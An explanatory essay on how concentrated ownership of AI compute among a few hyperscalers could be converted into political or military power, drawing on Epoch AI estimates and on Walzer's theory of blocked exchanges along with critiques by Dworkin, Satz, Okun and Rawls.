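# Concentrated AI compute and its conversion into political or military power

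## What AI compute is, who controls it, and how control can become power

AI compute is the processing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. Five American companies own most of the world's supply. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among the most capable, own very little of it and rent what they need. This concentration raises the questions of whether control of compute can become power over governments or armies, and whether anyone should try to prevent that.

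Conversion is the use of an advantage in one area to gain power in another, as when a landowner uses his wealth to buy a seat in parliament. Here the advantage is control of compute, and the power is political or military. Some writers want the law to block the conversion but leave ownership as it is. Others want to spread ownership so that nobody has enough compute to gain undue power from it. Defenders of private property would leave the owners alone, partly because they see private wealth as a check on the state. Some analysts doubt that a ban on buying power would achieve much, since a sufficiently advanced AI system might give its owner power without any purchase.

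### Chips, data centres and the cost of entry

An AI model is stored as a file of numbers, often many billions of them. During training, chips process vast quantities of data and gradually adjust these numbers until the model performs well. Running the finished model is called inference. A single answer takes very little computation compared with a training run, but the total adds up across many users. OpenAI serves around a billion people, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry.

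The same chips can train AI models and serve them to users. Anthropic uses more than a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips to do both for its Claude models, and it treats its compute as one shared pool. Tom's Hardware calculated in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that, of the company's roughly $8.9 billion in compute costs in the first half of 2026, at most 27% went on paying customers and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. This flexibility matters for power because a cluster that answers customers' queries this month could work for a political campaign or an army next month, with no change of hardware.

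Few organisations can afford to own frontier compute, the large clusters needed to train or widely run the most capable models. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of one campus, the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, that Anthropic uses, at about $35 billion. The site draws about 1.1 gigawatts and has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of comparison. Epoch AI reports that the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a budget that bought a leading cluster two years ago now buys a minor one. Even for the five largest owners, combined capital spending was on course to exceed cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to a June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

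### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. These companies are known as hyperscalers, which own and rent out very large amounts of computing capacity, though Meta fits the label loosely because it has no cloud division. Google alone held about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to around 5 million H100s, mostly in chips of its own design. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), all Chinese companies together held just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers.

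No public register lists who owns which chips, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates ownership from sales. Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute, has told investors that its four or five largest customers account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among the companies using financial analysts' estimates, then compares the result with each company's spending on capital equipment. It credits Google and Amazon with the chips they design for themselves. To add different chips together, it converts each into H100-equivalents by its peak speed at one kind of low-precision arithmetic, so a Google chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3.

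The 71% is therefore an informed estimate, and some parts of it are better supported than others. There is little evidence about Oracle's purchases or about who bought AMD's chips. Peak speed is a poor guide to how some chips perform in practice. The Chinese figure omits smuggled chips and any capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, although Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes near the millions of chips needed to close the gap. An earlier version of Epoch AI's estimate put the same five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Both versions show the share rising, but they differ by several percentage points on its level.

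Ownership shares could also have shifted considerably since the end of 2025, because the supply of chips is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's newest count, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, the chips sold during 2026 would exceed, in computing power, all those sold in previous years combined. The shift may not have favoured the hyperscalers, since Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter to January 2026 came mainly from other customers.

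### Owning, renting and using

Ranking by who uses the chips gives a different order. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for the five American developers with access to the most compute.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Mostly rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
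| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Its parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Mostly rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly its parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own |

Google owned nearly three times as much compute as OpenAI used, but its laboratory, DeepMind, may well have had less than OpenAI. About half of Google's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, and DeepMind shares the rest with advertising and recommendation systems. The ranges for DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither Google nor Meta publishes how it divides its compute.

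Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. The range mostly reflects uncertainty about how long chips take to start operating after they are sold. The five developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest likely went to smaller developers, freely downloadable models and the systems that choose what people see on social media.

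That picture may not last. In August 2026 Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that Anthropic and OpenAI would get about a third of the compute coming online in 2026 and 40% to 50% of what comes online in 2027. He argued that they can outbid other customers because they earn more from each chip than anyone else. Patel's totals include models that Amazon runs for its own cloud customers on Anthropic's behalf, which Epoch AI leaves out, so the two sets of figures are not exactly comparable. He also said the trend could break if, among other things, the price of compute rose steeply or rules delayed the release of the best models. The host described most of the world's compute as "owned by two labs", then corrected himself to say it would at least be serving their demand.

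The correction is substantial because a company's control over rented compute depends on a contract. Anthropic has promised to pay at least $111.1 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $31.4 billion to Microsoft over seven to ten years, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*. In its IPO prospectus, the company warned investors that its business could be harmed if suppliers curtailed, repriced or ended its access. Amazon and Google are unusually placed to do so because they invest in Anthropic, supply its computing power and compete with its models. Their cloud platforms also handled 47% of its 2025 sales, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). But they depend on Anthropic too, since each has strong reasons to keep a customer that has promised it more than $100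 billion.

The owner of AI compute is becoming harder to identify. Anthropic is moving towards dedicated data centres and chips that it leases directly, with much of the money coming from outside lenders. Epoch AI describes roughly $35 billion of debt to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic's use, much of it with conditional backing from the chip supplier Broadcom. Separate loans of about $15.2 billion finance the buildings, and Google offers support if the data-centre operator, Fluidstack, stops paying rent. The usual elements of ownership are therefore split among lender, guarantor, landlord and tenant. Epoch AI handles such cases informally and, where a developer uses a cloud company's chips, attributes them to the cloud company.

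Control of compute can be split between the company that owns a data centre and the company that uses it. SpaceXAI, for example, owns Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Anthropic uses. SpaceXAI decides whether to keep renting out the site and on what terms, while Anthropic decides which models run there and for whom. A law aimed at owners would therefore cover the hyperscalers but miss OpenAI almost entirely, and a law aimed at developers would miss owners that don't develop models.

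### Further up the supply chain

Data centre owners depend in turn on suppliers that few of their customers have heard of. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the stages of the supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 2,500. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

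Concentration on this scale rises steeply from the finished product towards the physical inputs. Use of AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud services 1,410. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms supply, scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and logic into a working AI chip, scores 8,100 because the Taiwanese company TSMC does about 90% of it. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so that stage scores the maximum of 10,000. A single country dominates production of some raw materials. China, for example, produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium.

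There are reasons to doubt the low scores. The score for models comes from a single platform, OpenRouter, where Chinese developers had about 66% of the activity in July 2026. That platform represents the wider market poorly, since OpenAI alone has a billion users. The cloud score is based on revenue, which Akimitsu calls a proxy for installed capacity. But a rough calculation from Epoch AI's ownership estimates gives a similar result. If Google holds 25% of the world's AI compute and the other four hyperscalers split another 46% evenly, their shares contribute about 1,150 points to the index, so five companies can own about 70% of the compute and still fall below the threshold. The index flags markets where firms may be able to raise prices, and it treats the firms as rivals. When they want the same thing from a government, their combined share may be more informative.

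Akimitsu argues that control of an input nobody else can supply is "convertible into leverage" over everything made from it. The leverage comes more from refusing to sell than from raising the price. When an input is a tiny part of a product's cost, as gallium is for a chip, even a large price rise barely changes the total, but losing the supply can stop production. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in 2023 and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024. This leverage affects future chips, since ASML could delay the next generation of factories, whereas a cloud company can cut off a customer whose models are running today.

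### From compute to power

For much of history, people assumed that wealth and power went together. In the tenth century, a Byzantine emperor forbade poor peasants to sell land to nobles, officially to protect the peasants but more likely to keep the nobles from growing strong enough to challenge him. Bennett, Brouwer and Claassen, in *The Wealth-Power Nexus*, contrast this episode with liberalism's later attempt to separate a public sphere, where citizens have equal political standing, from a private economy, where people may be very unequal but, in principle, do not rule one another. The philosopher Michael Walzer developed a related idea, that each sphere of social life has its own rule for distributing its goods.

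They describe two ways that private wealth can cross the line between public and private. In one, which they call "wealth in the state", the rich gain influence over public policy and so use the government's power for their own ends. This influence can be deliberate, as with lobbying and election spending, but it doesn't have to be. A government may soften a rule because it fears that investors will leave, even if none has threatened to. Influence that comes from others' dependence on an owner's investment or services is structural power, and a region that has staked its growth on new data centres is an obvious place where it could arise.

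The other way is "power in the economy", where a wealthy person or company rules over others without going through the state. How much of this exists depends on what one counts as power. Libertarians count force or fraud, and many economists count the ability to set prices. A more radical view holds that unequal property is already unequal power. Someone with that view would be troubled by Amazon's and Google's position in relation to Anthropic. An economist might take an interest in it, and a libertarian would not object as long as everyone had signed freely.

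Economic and political power can feed each other. Walmart spends $6 million to $8 million a year on lobbying in the United States and supports the federal food-stamp programme, from which it takes about $13 billion in revenue, partly from its own employees. Similarly, tax relief or priority connections to the electricity grid could help a compute owner build more data centres, which would strengthen its case for further government favours.

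Bennett and colleagues' scheme covers politics and markets but not armed force, so applying it to compute requires adding a military route. A company can supply an armed force with computing capacity or models that the force comes to rely on. It can refuse to supply them to one side in a war or for one kind of operation. It can also use force itself, by operating weapons or conducting cyberattacks under its own command. Supply and refusal are ordinary commercial acts that don't require bribing an official or funding a candidate. How much power they give a company depends on how quickly the armed force could find a replacement. The distinction between owning and using compute matters here too, partly because both the company that owns the compute and the company that rents it can refuse service.

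To these crossings Bennett and colleagues match four kinds of response.

- Insulation leaves wealth unequal and tries to keep it from influencing the state, through anti-corruption law, limits on political finance or constitutional design.
- Market regulation corrects failures in the economy itself. Competition law is the main example, and for compute it might cover mergers or the terms on which cloud companies serve their rivals.
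- Redistribution changes who holds wealth, whether through a welfare state or through more ambitious schemes that give every citizen capital or an income.
- Economic democracy brings public forms of accountability into private business, with votes for workers, shared ownership of a common resource or a public voice in how companies are run.

By definition, insulation addresses only the influence of wealth on the state, not power in the economy. The other three approaches address economic power directly and may also make the influence of wealth on politics less harmful. Bennett and colleagues expect the four to work better together than alone, since none is likely to succeed completely.

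The scheme fits only part of the dispute over compute. Blocking conversion is a form of insulation, extended from elections to armies. Dispersal, which means spreading ownership or control, draws on the other three responses. Those who would leave private owners alone mostly share the libertarian's narrow idea of power, so they see much less that needs a remedy. The scheme does not easily accommodate the claim that advanced AI escapes any ban on purchases. Insulation works by restricting what money can buy, but a company whose own systems could persuade voters or break into military networks could gain power without buying it.

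## Walzer's case for blocking the conversion of one good into another

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer makes the fullest argument for blocking conversion. He asks how a society can be egalitarian without giving everyone the same possessions. In *Walzer and Justice*, Reiner (2025) ranks Walzer's account as the main social-democratic alternative to John Rawls's liberal theory and Robert Nozick's libertarian one. Walzer was writing about money and state power, but his argument applies to any asset whose owners might use it to get things they have no other claim to.

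### Social meanings and complex equality

Walzer starts from the goods a society distributes, such as money, medical care, schooling, public office and honours. People create these goods together and come to share an understanding of what each one is for. The same object can be a different good in a different setting, as when bread is food at dinner but the body of Christ at communion.

Walzer argues that people should distribute the good according to that shared understanding. If medical care exists to restore health, it should go to the sick. Civil service posts should go to qualified applicants, and commodities to whoever agrees to pay for them. In politics, citizens start as equals, and power goes to those who can persuade the rest. Medicine, the civil service, the market and politics are therefore separate spheres.

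Walzer accepts inequality inside a sphere if it comes from that sphere's own rule, as when a shrewd merchant grows rich or a persuasive politician wins office. He also tolerates monopoly, in which one person or group holds most of a good. His main objection is to dominance, the ability to use one good to obtain others outside its own sphere. He would forbid giving anyone a good merely because they hold some other good, without regard to the meaning of the good being given.

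A society that kept to this rule would have what Walzer calls complex equality. The winner and loser of an election would be unequal in politics, but the winner's office would not bring her better medical care or a better school for her children, and the loser might be richer or more widely admired.

The word "merely" matters because it allows a rich woman to hold office if the voters chose her for her arguments. Whether she may hold it depends on why she got it, and outsiders often can't observe that. Laws therefore tend to forbid a particular kind of exchange, such as paying for votes, that almost always indicates a wrong reason.

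Walzer's theory also depends on a bet that the same people would not be the most successful in every sphere. As Reiner explains, Walzer admits that advantages in a capitalist society convert into one another in subtle and indirect ways, but he thinks the bet is worth making because human talents are so varied, from mechanical skill to compassion. Compute makes the bet riskier because a single asset is useful in a hospital, a school, an election campaign and an army. An owner who followed the rule of every sphere could still end up near the top of several.

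### Why Walzer tolerates monopoly

Someone worried about concentrated compute might prefer to reduce the concentration itself. Walzer calls the general form of this approach "simple equality", in which everyone has the same amount of the dominant good. If a government gives every citizen the same sum of money, some will soon have more than others as people spend, save and trade. The government has to keep stepping in to make the sums equal again.

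Equalizing money also shifts competition to other goods. If nobody can buy an advantage, families compete harder over education, and the most talented secure the best schools and then the best jobs. The government then has to restrain the talented too. Each intervention gives officials more say over who gets what, until state power becomes the new dominant good and the one ambitious people want most. Citizens could guard against this by spreading political power widely among themselves, but Walzer thinks a state weakened in that way could not check the new monopolies. Blocking conversion requires less state intervention, because it lets holdings vary within each sphere and only stops people from using them to gain advantages in another.

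Equal ownership of compute would require an agency that traced chips, vetoed purchases and reassigned capacity whenever one company grew faster than another. Whoever controlled the agency might have more power over compute than any hyperscaler has now. This objection has much less force against milder measures. A ban on certain mergers does not require constant equalising, and Walzer accepts redistributive taxes, trade unions and some cooperative control of firms as ways to limit what wealth can do. He may underestimate the power needed to stop one good from being converted into another, since an official who decides which political spending is lawful can use that power against opponents.

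### What money may not buy

The fourth chapter of *Spheres of Justice* lists fourteen blocked exchanges, trades that law or custom forbids because the thing traded should not be for sale. Nobody may sell a human being. Citizens don't have to pay for free speech, the right to marry or permission to leave the country. Criminal justice, prizes, friendship and divine grace are not for sale. Everyone receives basic police protection and schooling, though the rich can buy extra. Minimum wages and safety laws block bargains that workers would accept only out of desperation. The list also includes crimes for hire and the trade in stolen goods.

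Walzer's entries on politics cover power, influence and office. According to *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a reader's summary of the chapter, citizens cannot sell their votes and officials cannot sell their decisions. Nobody may buy a political post. Walzer also lists exemption from military service, citing an 1863 Civil War law that let a drafted man pay $300 to stay at home. Rioters in New York attacked the draft that summer. Walzer held that the state should not have imposed a dangerous duty on some citizens and excused others for a fee.

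Walzer's list of blocked exchanges is clearest about things a compute owner might do that are already crimes. It includes "influence", but its examples, vote-selling and bribery, are poor guides to judging a lawful donation or a lobbying campaign. Its military entry concerns the citizen's duty to serve and does not cover who may supply an army or refuse to. Judging those cases requires returning to Walzer's general rule and asking what political office and military command are for.

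### Pullman and the right to govern

Walzer's example of an owner who overstepped is George Pullman, a maker of railway sleeping cars, who built a town for his workers near Chicago in the 1880s. His company owned and rented out the homes and public buildings, and it made the rules for residents. The National Park Service's *Planned Communities and Pullman* describes the town as one of the most influential planned company towns in America.

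In 1894 the company cut wages without cutting rents, and its workers went on strike. President Cleveland sent in 12,000 federal troops, according to a University of Sydney (2016) review of Stanley Buder's history of the town. Even Chicago businessmen blamed the company for the conflict, and the Illinois Supreme Court later ordered it to give up the town.

Any owner of private infrastructure could use Pullman's defence, which was that he had put up the money and taken the risk, and that nobody had forced the residents to move in. Walzer accepts those facts but denies that they gave Pullman a right to govern. Walzer argues that investment can entitle an owner to rent and profit, but authority over a community has to come from the people who live under it, and they do not give it up by signing a lease.

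Walzer then extends the argument to factories, whose owners also make rules and punish people who break them. The usual objection is that capitalist property, unlike a feudal lord's estate, does not rest on armed force and that workers come willingly, but Pullman's tenants had come willingly too. Walzer concludes that workers should share in running large firms, a far more contested claim than the one about towns. A reader can accept that residents should govern their town and still think a workplace is different because people leave it every evening and can leave for good.

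The court's reasoning supports Walzer less than its result does. The court held that the company's charter did not authorise it to own a town. Nineteenth-century charters listed permitted activities narrowly, but modern companies can usually pursue any lawful business, so a court could not stop a compute owner's expansion on the same ground.

A year after the book, Walzer presented the same idea as an extension of liberalism in "Liberalism and the Art of Separation" (1984), which The New York Sun's *Between Liberalism and Leftism* discusses. He described liberalism as "a world of walls" in which each wall creates a new liberty. The most familiar wall separates church and state, and others separate the state from the market, the church from the university and public from private life. Walzer argued that liberals had built these walls mainly to contain governments and churches and had paid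 too little attention to the wealthy, who can also govern people. On this view, a rule that keeps compute owners out of public office has the same purpose as a rule that keeps bishops out of it. The separation also protects compute owners from the government. A government that threatened to withhold a building permit unless a company changed what its models tell users about politics would be converting political power into control over those models.

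### Applying the theory to a compute owner

If a company owned a fifth of the world's frontier compute, rented most of it out and ran its own AI models on the rest, Walzer's theory would allow it to sell that capacity as an ordinary market activity, even if it became extremely rich. Its share of the supply is a matter of monopoly, and competition authorities might object to its prices for reasons that don't depend on Walzer. Walzer's objection would apply if the company made customers support its preferred energy bill as a condition of service, because it would then be using their need for chips to direct their politics.

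Funding candidates is the clearest violation. Elections are supposed to give power to people who persuade their fellow citizens, and a candidate who wins because of the company's money has not won by persuasion. Giving a candidate free computing time is as much a violation as giving cash. Under Walzer's theory, the company's executives can still vote, argue and stand for office like anyone else. Lobbying is harder to judge. Legislators have a good reason to listen when the company's engineers tell them how much power a data centre draws, because the information bears on the law they are writing. They would be wrong to take the meeting only because the company might build its next site elsewhere.

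An army that rents computing capacity on normal terms is an ordinary customer, and the company may turn the work down, since the market's own rules let sellers refuse a sale. The problem arises when the army could not replace the company's service before a war was over. A contract term that excludes some kind of operation might then determine what the army does. Such decisions belong to elected governments and the officers who answer to them, but the company would be making one merely because it owned the machines. On Walzer's theory, that would be wrong even if the company's judgement were better than the government's.

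Taken strictly, though, this would count every refusal to a dependent buyer as a seizure of power, and the seller would lose the freedom to refuse when it mattered most. One could plausibly distinguish a limit the company announces before signing, on work it will not take part in, from a threat to cut off service during an operation unless the government changes its policy. Walzer did not address this case, and his theory alone does not establish exactly where to draw the line.

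The Pullman argument bears on how the company treats its users. Most terms of service resemble the rules of a hotel more than the government of a town, because users who dislike them can go elsewhere. They become more like government as leaving gets harder and the rules reach further into people's lives. If most people came to depend on one company's models to find work, deal with officials and follow the news, a rule about which political opinions those models would help express would be close to legislation. Walzer's reasoning about Pullman implies that users should then have a say in making that rule. That remedy is a form of economic democracy and goes beyond blocking an exchange.

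Walzer's remedy of blocking exchanges does not work against structural power. If a regional government weakened its water rules for fear of losing a company's data centres, the result would violate Walzer's general rule, but there would be no exchange to block.

### Digital expertise as the dominant good

Walzer saw money as the good most likely to overrun other spheres in a capitalist society. In *Sphere transgressions*, Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024) argue that digital products and expertise now have a similar reach. They call it a "sphere transgression" when someone uses an advantage in one sphere to gain a dominant position in another, and they apply the term to the spread of large technology companies into health, education, farming and public administration.

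The argument starts with what criticisms based on privacy and market power miss. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Google and Apple built software that let phones record contacts between people while protecting their privacy. Critics concerned about data protection had little to object to, yet the software gave the two companies a role in managing an epidemic. Market power explains more of the companies' influence, but hospitals and schools also want their skills, which are distinct from their wealth or market share.

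*From hostile worlds to multiple spheres* (Sharon, 2021) examines how companies and their partners justified their work in medicine. Their public statements mostly appealed to patients' empowerment, expertise with data and benefits to society, and seldom to profit or free trade. Medical researchers gave similar justifications. The protocol for a Dutch study of Parkinson's disease, for instance, cited the analytical capabilities of Verily, a sister company of Google. As Sharon acknowledges, such statements are weak evidence of motives. But they do show the grounds on which institutions accept the companies, and a law that covered only improper payments would not address those grounds.

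Stevens and colleagues propose adding a digital sphere to Walzer's theory to cover these cases. Its main good is digital products and expertise, and its rule of distribution is a form of merit. Companies that built better products have earned their lead there, but that lead gives them no claim to shape medicine or schooling. Stevens and colleagues acknowledge in a note that some of the companies' success came from abusing customers' data, unlawful conduct and buying smaller rivals.

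They also question whether digital technology forms its own sphere, since it may run through all of society, unlike health or education, which have their own institutions and purposes. They leave the question open and defend the digital sphere as a useful concept for identifying problems. That may be enough for a research programme, but it is a weak basis for a law, because a legislator would have to define where the digital sphere ends.

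Compute also fits the proposal badly because companies get frontier compute mostly by paying for it, whereas they can earn expertise through their own work. A company that paid for its data centres out of advertising profits would have converted money into a digital advantage before it approached any hospital or army. Merit still partly explains who owns compute, since Google's in-house chips are partly a product of its expertise. But if merit is the proper rule, much of today's compute ownership needs a different justification.

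Stevens and colleagues are more persuasive about demand. They point out that institutions and policymakers often invite the companies in, partly because the public sector has come to be seen as bad at building digital systems. Stevens and colleagues want researchers to study the institutions as closely as the suppliers. The same applies to a defence ministry that depends on a private supplier after years of choosing not to build its own data centres. A rule that restrained only the supplier would not remove the source of that dependence.

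The articles they introduce show how varied such dependence can be. One examines IDEMIA, a French security company whose privately run identification system serves Colombia's civic registry. Another describes how legal expertise and values move in the opposite direction, into technology companies, through bodies such as Facebook's Oversight Board, and raises the question of whether some crossings do good. If some do, whether a crossing is unjust has to depend on how it affects the purposes of the sphere the company enters and the people who are supposed to be in charge there.

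### Do people share the meanings?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticized the foundation of the theory in his review of the book in The New York Review of Books in April 1983. He argued that if justice means following a society's shared understandings, the theory has nothing to offer when people disagree, as they do about almost every serious question of justice. One of his examples was money in politics. He noted that wealth influences elections mainly by buying television time, and rarely by buying votes. Supporters of spending limits say that money should not buy office, while opponents say that the limits violate free speech and property rights. Dworkin saw no settled answer about which sphere the question belonged to.

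Dworkin suspected that Walzer reached firm conclusions only by tacitly assuming that a fixed set of spheres existed in advance and that a society had to accept each of them whole. Walzer held, for instance, that a community which pays for some medical care must make that care equally available to everyone. Dworkin replied that justice might require a basic level for the poor and still let the rich buy more. He also wrote that justice is "our critic not our mirror", and objected to the idea that a caste system could be just wherever tradition accepted it.

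Walzer answered in The New York Review of Books that July. He distinguished disagreement within a tradition from disagreement between people of radically different traditions. Americans who argue about affirmative action mostly accept that jobs have something to do with talent, so they share an understanding of what jobs are for and disagree about how to interpret it. Where traditions diverge, politics may have to find an accommodation. He denied that his spheres were fixed, since a good could have a mixed rule of distribution and the boundaries could move over time. He compared his method to the one Dworkin had recommended to judges, which is to find the principles underlying past decisions and use them to decide new cases.

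In his rejoinder, Dworkin asked what makes one interpretation better than another. American practice on medical care was mixed, and one could read it as a market with exceptions, as a commitment to need with lapses, or as a deliberate compromise. Dworkin's ideal judge chose between readings by asking which came closest to abstract justice. Walzer could not use that test without giving up his claim that justice depends on a society's own understandings.

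The same difficulty arises with a compute owner's political spending. If a country punishes bribery but permits large political donations, its citizens might believe that money should not buy power but fail to act on that belief, or they might believe that spending money on politics is a liberty, with bribery as the exception. Walzer can argue for the first reading by pointing to equal votes and the purpose of elections. This is a good argument, but much of its force comes from the value of political equality, which people could defend whether or not their neighbours shared it, as Rawls and others do when they argue for limits on political money.

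So after the exchange, the theory still has a strong case against a compute owner who bribes a minister, but a much weaker one against donations, where most of the practical dispute lies. Dworkin's point about caste also suggests a risk. If citizens came to think it natural for technology companies to make public decisions, a theory built on citizens' understandings might lose its reason to object. Walzer would look for older principles that citizens still half remembered, but those might eventually be forgotten.

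The argument continues in more recent work. Reiner argues that deep agreement lies beneath the quarrels of polarised countries and that Walzer's approach can bring it out. In the same volume, the sociologist Steven Lukes devotes a chapter to whether any shared understandings survive.

### Is money the problem?

Judith Andre's "Blocked Exchanges: A Taxonomy" (1992) classifies the limits in Walzer's list. According to the abstract on PhilPeople's *Judith Andre* page, the framework draws on ownership, alienation (transferring something to someone else) and what markets do to exchanges and the people in them. Dominance is one of several grounds in this framework for limiting a market.

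Andre's distinctions help identify where to block the conversion of compute into power. A citizen has a vote but may not transfer it, even as a gift. An official's decision was never the official's property. A company, by contrast, can own, lend, give away and sell compute. The prohibition therefore has to apply to the vote or the decision, and it should apply whether or not the parties call their arrangement a sale. An official who promises a favourable ruling has given away something that belongs to the public, even if the official asks for nothing in return.

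Waldron (1995), in *Money and Complex Equality*, argues that Walzer misunderstands what money does to the meanings of goods. He thinks it is a mistake to sort goods mainly by whether people may exchange them for money, and that some monetary transactions are wrong for other reasons. He also wants people to question the meanings they inherit, which brings him close to Dworkin.

The form of payment is a poor guide to whether a compute owner's dealings with government are corrupt. The company could offer an official's campaign free use of its models, give a ministry priority during a chip shortage or hire an official's relative. None of these would put cash in the official's hands, yet each could corrupt a decision as badly as a cash bribe. Many cash payments, such as the price an army pays for computing time, are harmless. Walzer's general rule survives this criticism fairly well because it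 covers any good that commands another. His list is more vulnerable, since its title and most of its entries are about what money can buy.

### What compute is for

Compute is a hard case for a theory of social meanings because few people outside the industry have had reason to form a view of it. Companies treat it as a commodity to rent out and borrow against. Governments that control exports of chips or chip materials treat it as a strategic asset. Someone who sees it as a utility, like electricity, would expect its owners to serve all customers on fair terms. These views imply different rules for distributing compute, and none is yet widely shared.

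For most of the acts considered above, Walzer's theory does not need a settled meaning for compute. If it did, Dworkin's objection would be fatal here. Walzer's rule depends on the meaning of the good that someone is trying to get. Buying a judge's verdict is wrong because of what verdicts are for, whether the buyer offers cash or computing time. Likewise, an owner who trades computing time for a minister's decision violates a long-established understanding of public office.

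The meaning of compute matters more for deciding who should have it in the first place. Today Walzer's theory gives little reason to object to one company owning a fifth of the supply, as long as the company stays within the market. That could change if people came to regard access to AI as they now regard schooling, as something every citizen needs to take part in common life. The theory would then support distributing some compute by need or citizenship, and a company could no longer claim all of its chips just because it had paid for them. Walzer's reply to Dworkin allows meanings to shift in this way, but it offers no test for when one has shifted.

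## Other arguments for keeping wealth out of politics and war

Walzer bases his limits on the shared meanings of goods. In *Why Some Things Should Not Be for Sale*, Satz (2010) considers this a hopeless basis for limiting markets in general. Like Dworkin, she doubts that people agree on what goods mean, and she adds that even when they do, the meaning seldom determines whether a market should distribute the good. For example, a believer can buy a Bible without thinking that its price measures its worth, and someone who regards health care as a right can still favour private insurance with public cover for the poor.

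Other arguments for preventing the conversion of wealth into political or military power start from equal citizenship, from the danger of depending on someone else's goodwill, or from the conditions under which anyone may govern others. They differ most when applied to particular acts. Suppose a company that owns a lot of compute donates to a candidate. It also hosts a ministry's computer systems and could cut them off, though it never has. And it forbids the army to use its AI models for a certain kind of operation.

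### Votes, military duty and political influence

In 1970, the economist James Tobin argued for what he called specific egalitarianism, the view that society should distribute certain scarce goods less unequally than the ability to pay for them. *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (Dimand, 2003), which borrows the title of Tobin's article, notes that Tobin wanted cash payments for the poor, like the free-market economist Milton Friedman. Unlike Friedman's school, Tobin also wanted goods "essential to life and citizenship" to be distributed equally, outside the market.

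Tobin remarked that any good graduate student could prove that a voluntary sale of votes benefits both the buyer and the seller, so the case for a ban has to come from somewhere else. *Rights and Dollars* (Okun 2016, first published in 1975) rejects the usual argument that if Ann buys Bob's vote she gains power over Carl, because Carl could have outbid her in an open auction. The sale harms outsiders because the winner of a vote takes everything. If five people are split three to two and one of the majority sells to the other side, the result flips and the other two majority votes become worthless, although their owners took no part in the sale.

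Okun also argues that someone who can buy your vote, or your favourable number in a draft lottery, can buy power over you, and that the people most likely to sell are those under the greatest financial pressure. Tobin similarly thought a volunteer army resembled the old practice of paying for a substitute, because it leaves the danger to those with the worst alternatives. These arguments lead to a simple block, under which nobody may transfer a vote and the state assigns wartime service by lot.

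The main objection to specific egalitarianism is that cash would serve people better. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a petrol shortage in which the government gives every family coupons that cannot be sold. A poor family without a car would rather have food. If it could sell its coupons to a rich family that wanted more petrol, both would gain, so the government might as well let the price rise, tax the increase and give the money to the poor. Satz answers with an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A starving man may have a claim on others for food, but they do not owe him the money for a monument to his god, even if he would rather have that. A claim to a particular good is not always a claim to its value in cash. The objection is even weaker for votes, because paying the seller does nothing for the other citizens whose votes have lost their effect.

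Tobin's principle doesn't directly cover donations, because a donation transfers no vote. Okun extended the argument by saying that some kinds of political spending "counterfeit" votes, since they give the spender more influence than one ballot allows. He wanted public funding for campaigns and drastic limits on donations. He thought lobbyists should be allowed to present evidence, however self-serving, and to threaten to vote against an official, but not to offer money, gifts or jobs. He also wanted to bar former officials from lobbying for several years. Okun preferred such rules to breaking up large firms, because splitting a $20 billion corporation into ten would still leave ten companies big enough to buy influence.

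Rawls gave the demand for equal influence a more systematic basis. His first principle of justice guarantees everyone the same basic liberties, and he added that the political ones must have what he called their fair value. Citizens who are similarly able and motivated should have roughly the same chance of winning office and influencing political decisions, whatever their wealth. Rawls singled out the political liberties because people use them to compete for a limited number of offices and limited public attention. Unlike her freedom of worship, a rich citizen's influence over an election therefore leaves other citizens with less.

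Large donations are therefore wrong on Rawls's view even if the candidate promises nothing in return and every voter thinks donations are a normal part of politics. His argument fills the gap that Dworkin found in Walzer's theory. The block that matches this argument is a limit on contributions, together with public funding, under rules that favour no political opinion. Free computing time for a campaign would count towards the limit at its market price.

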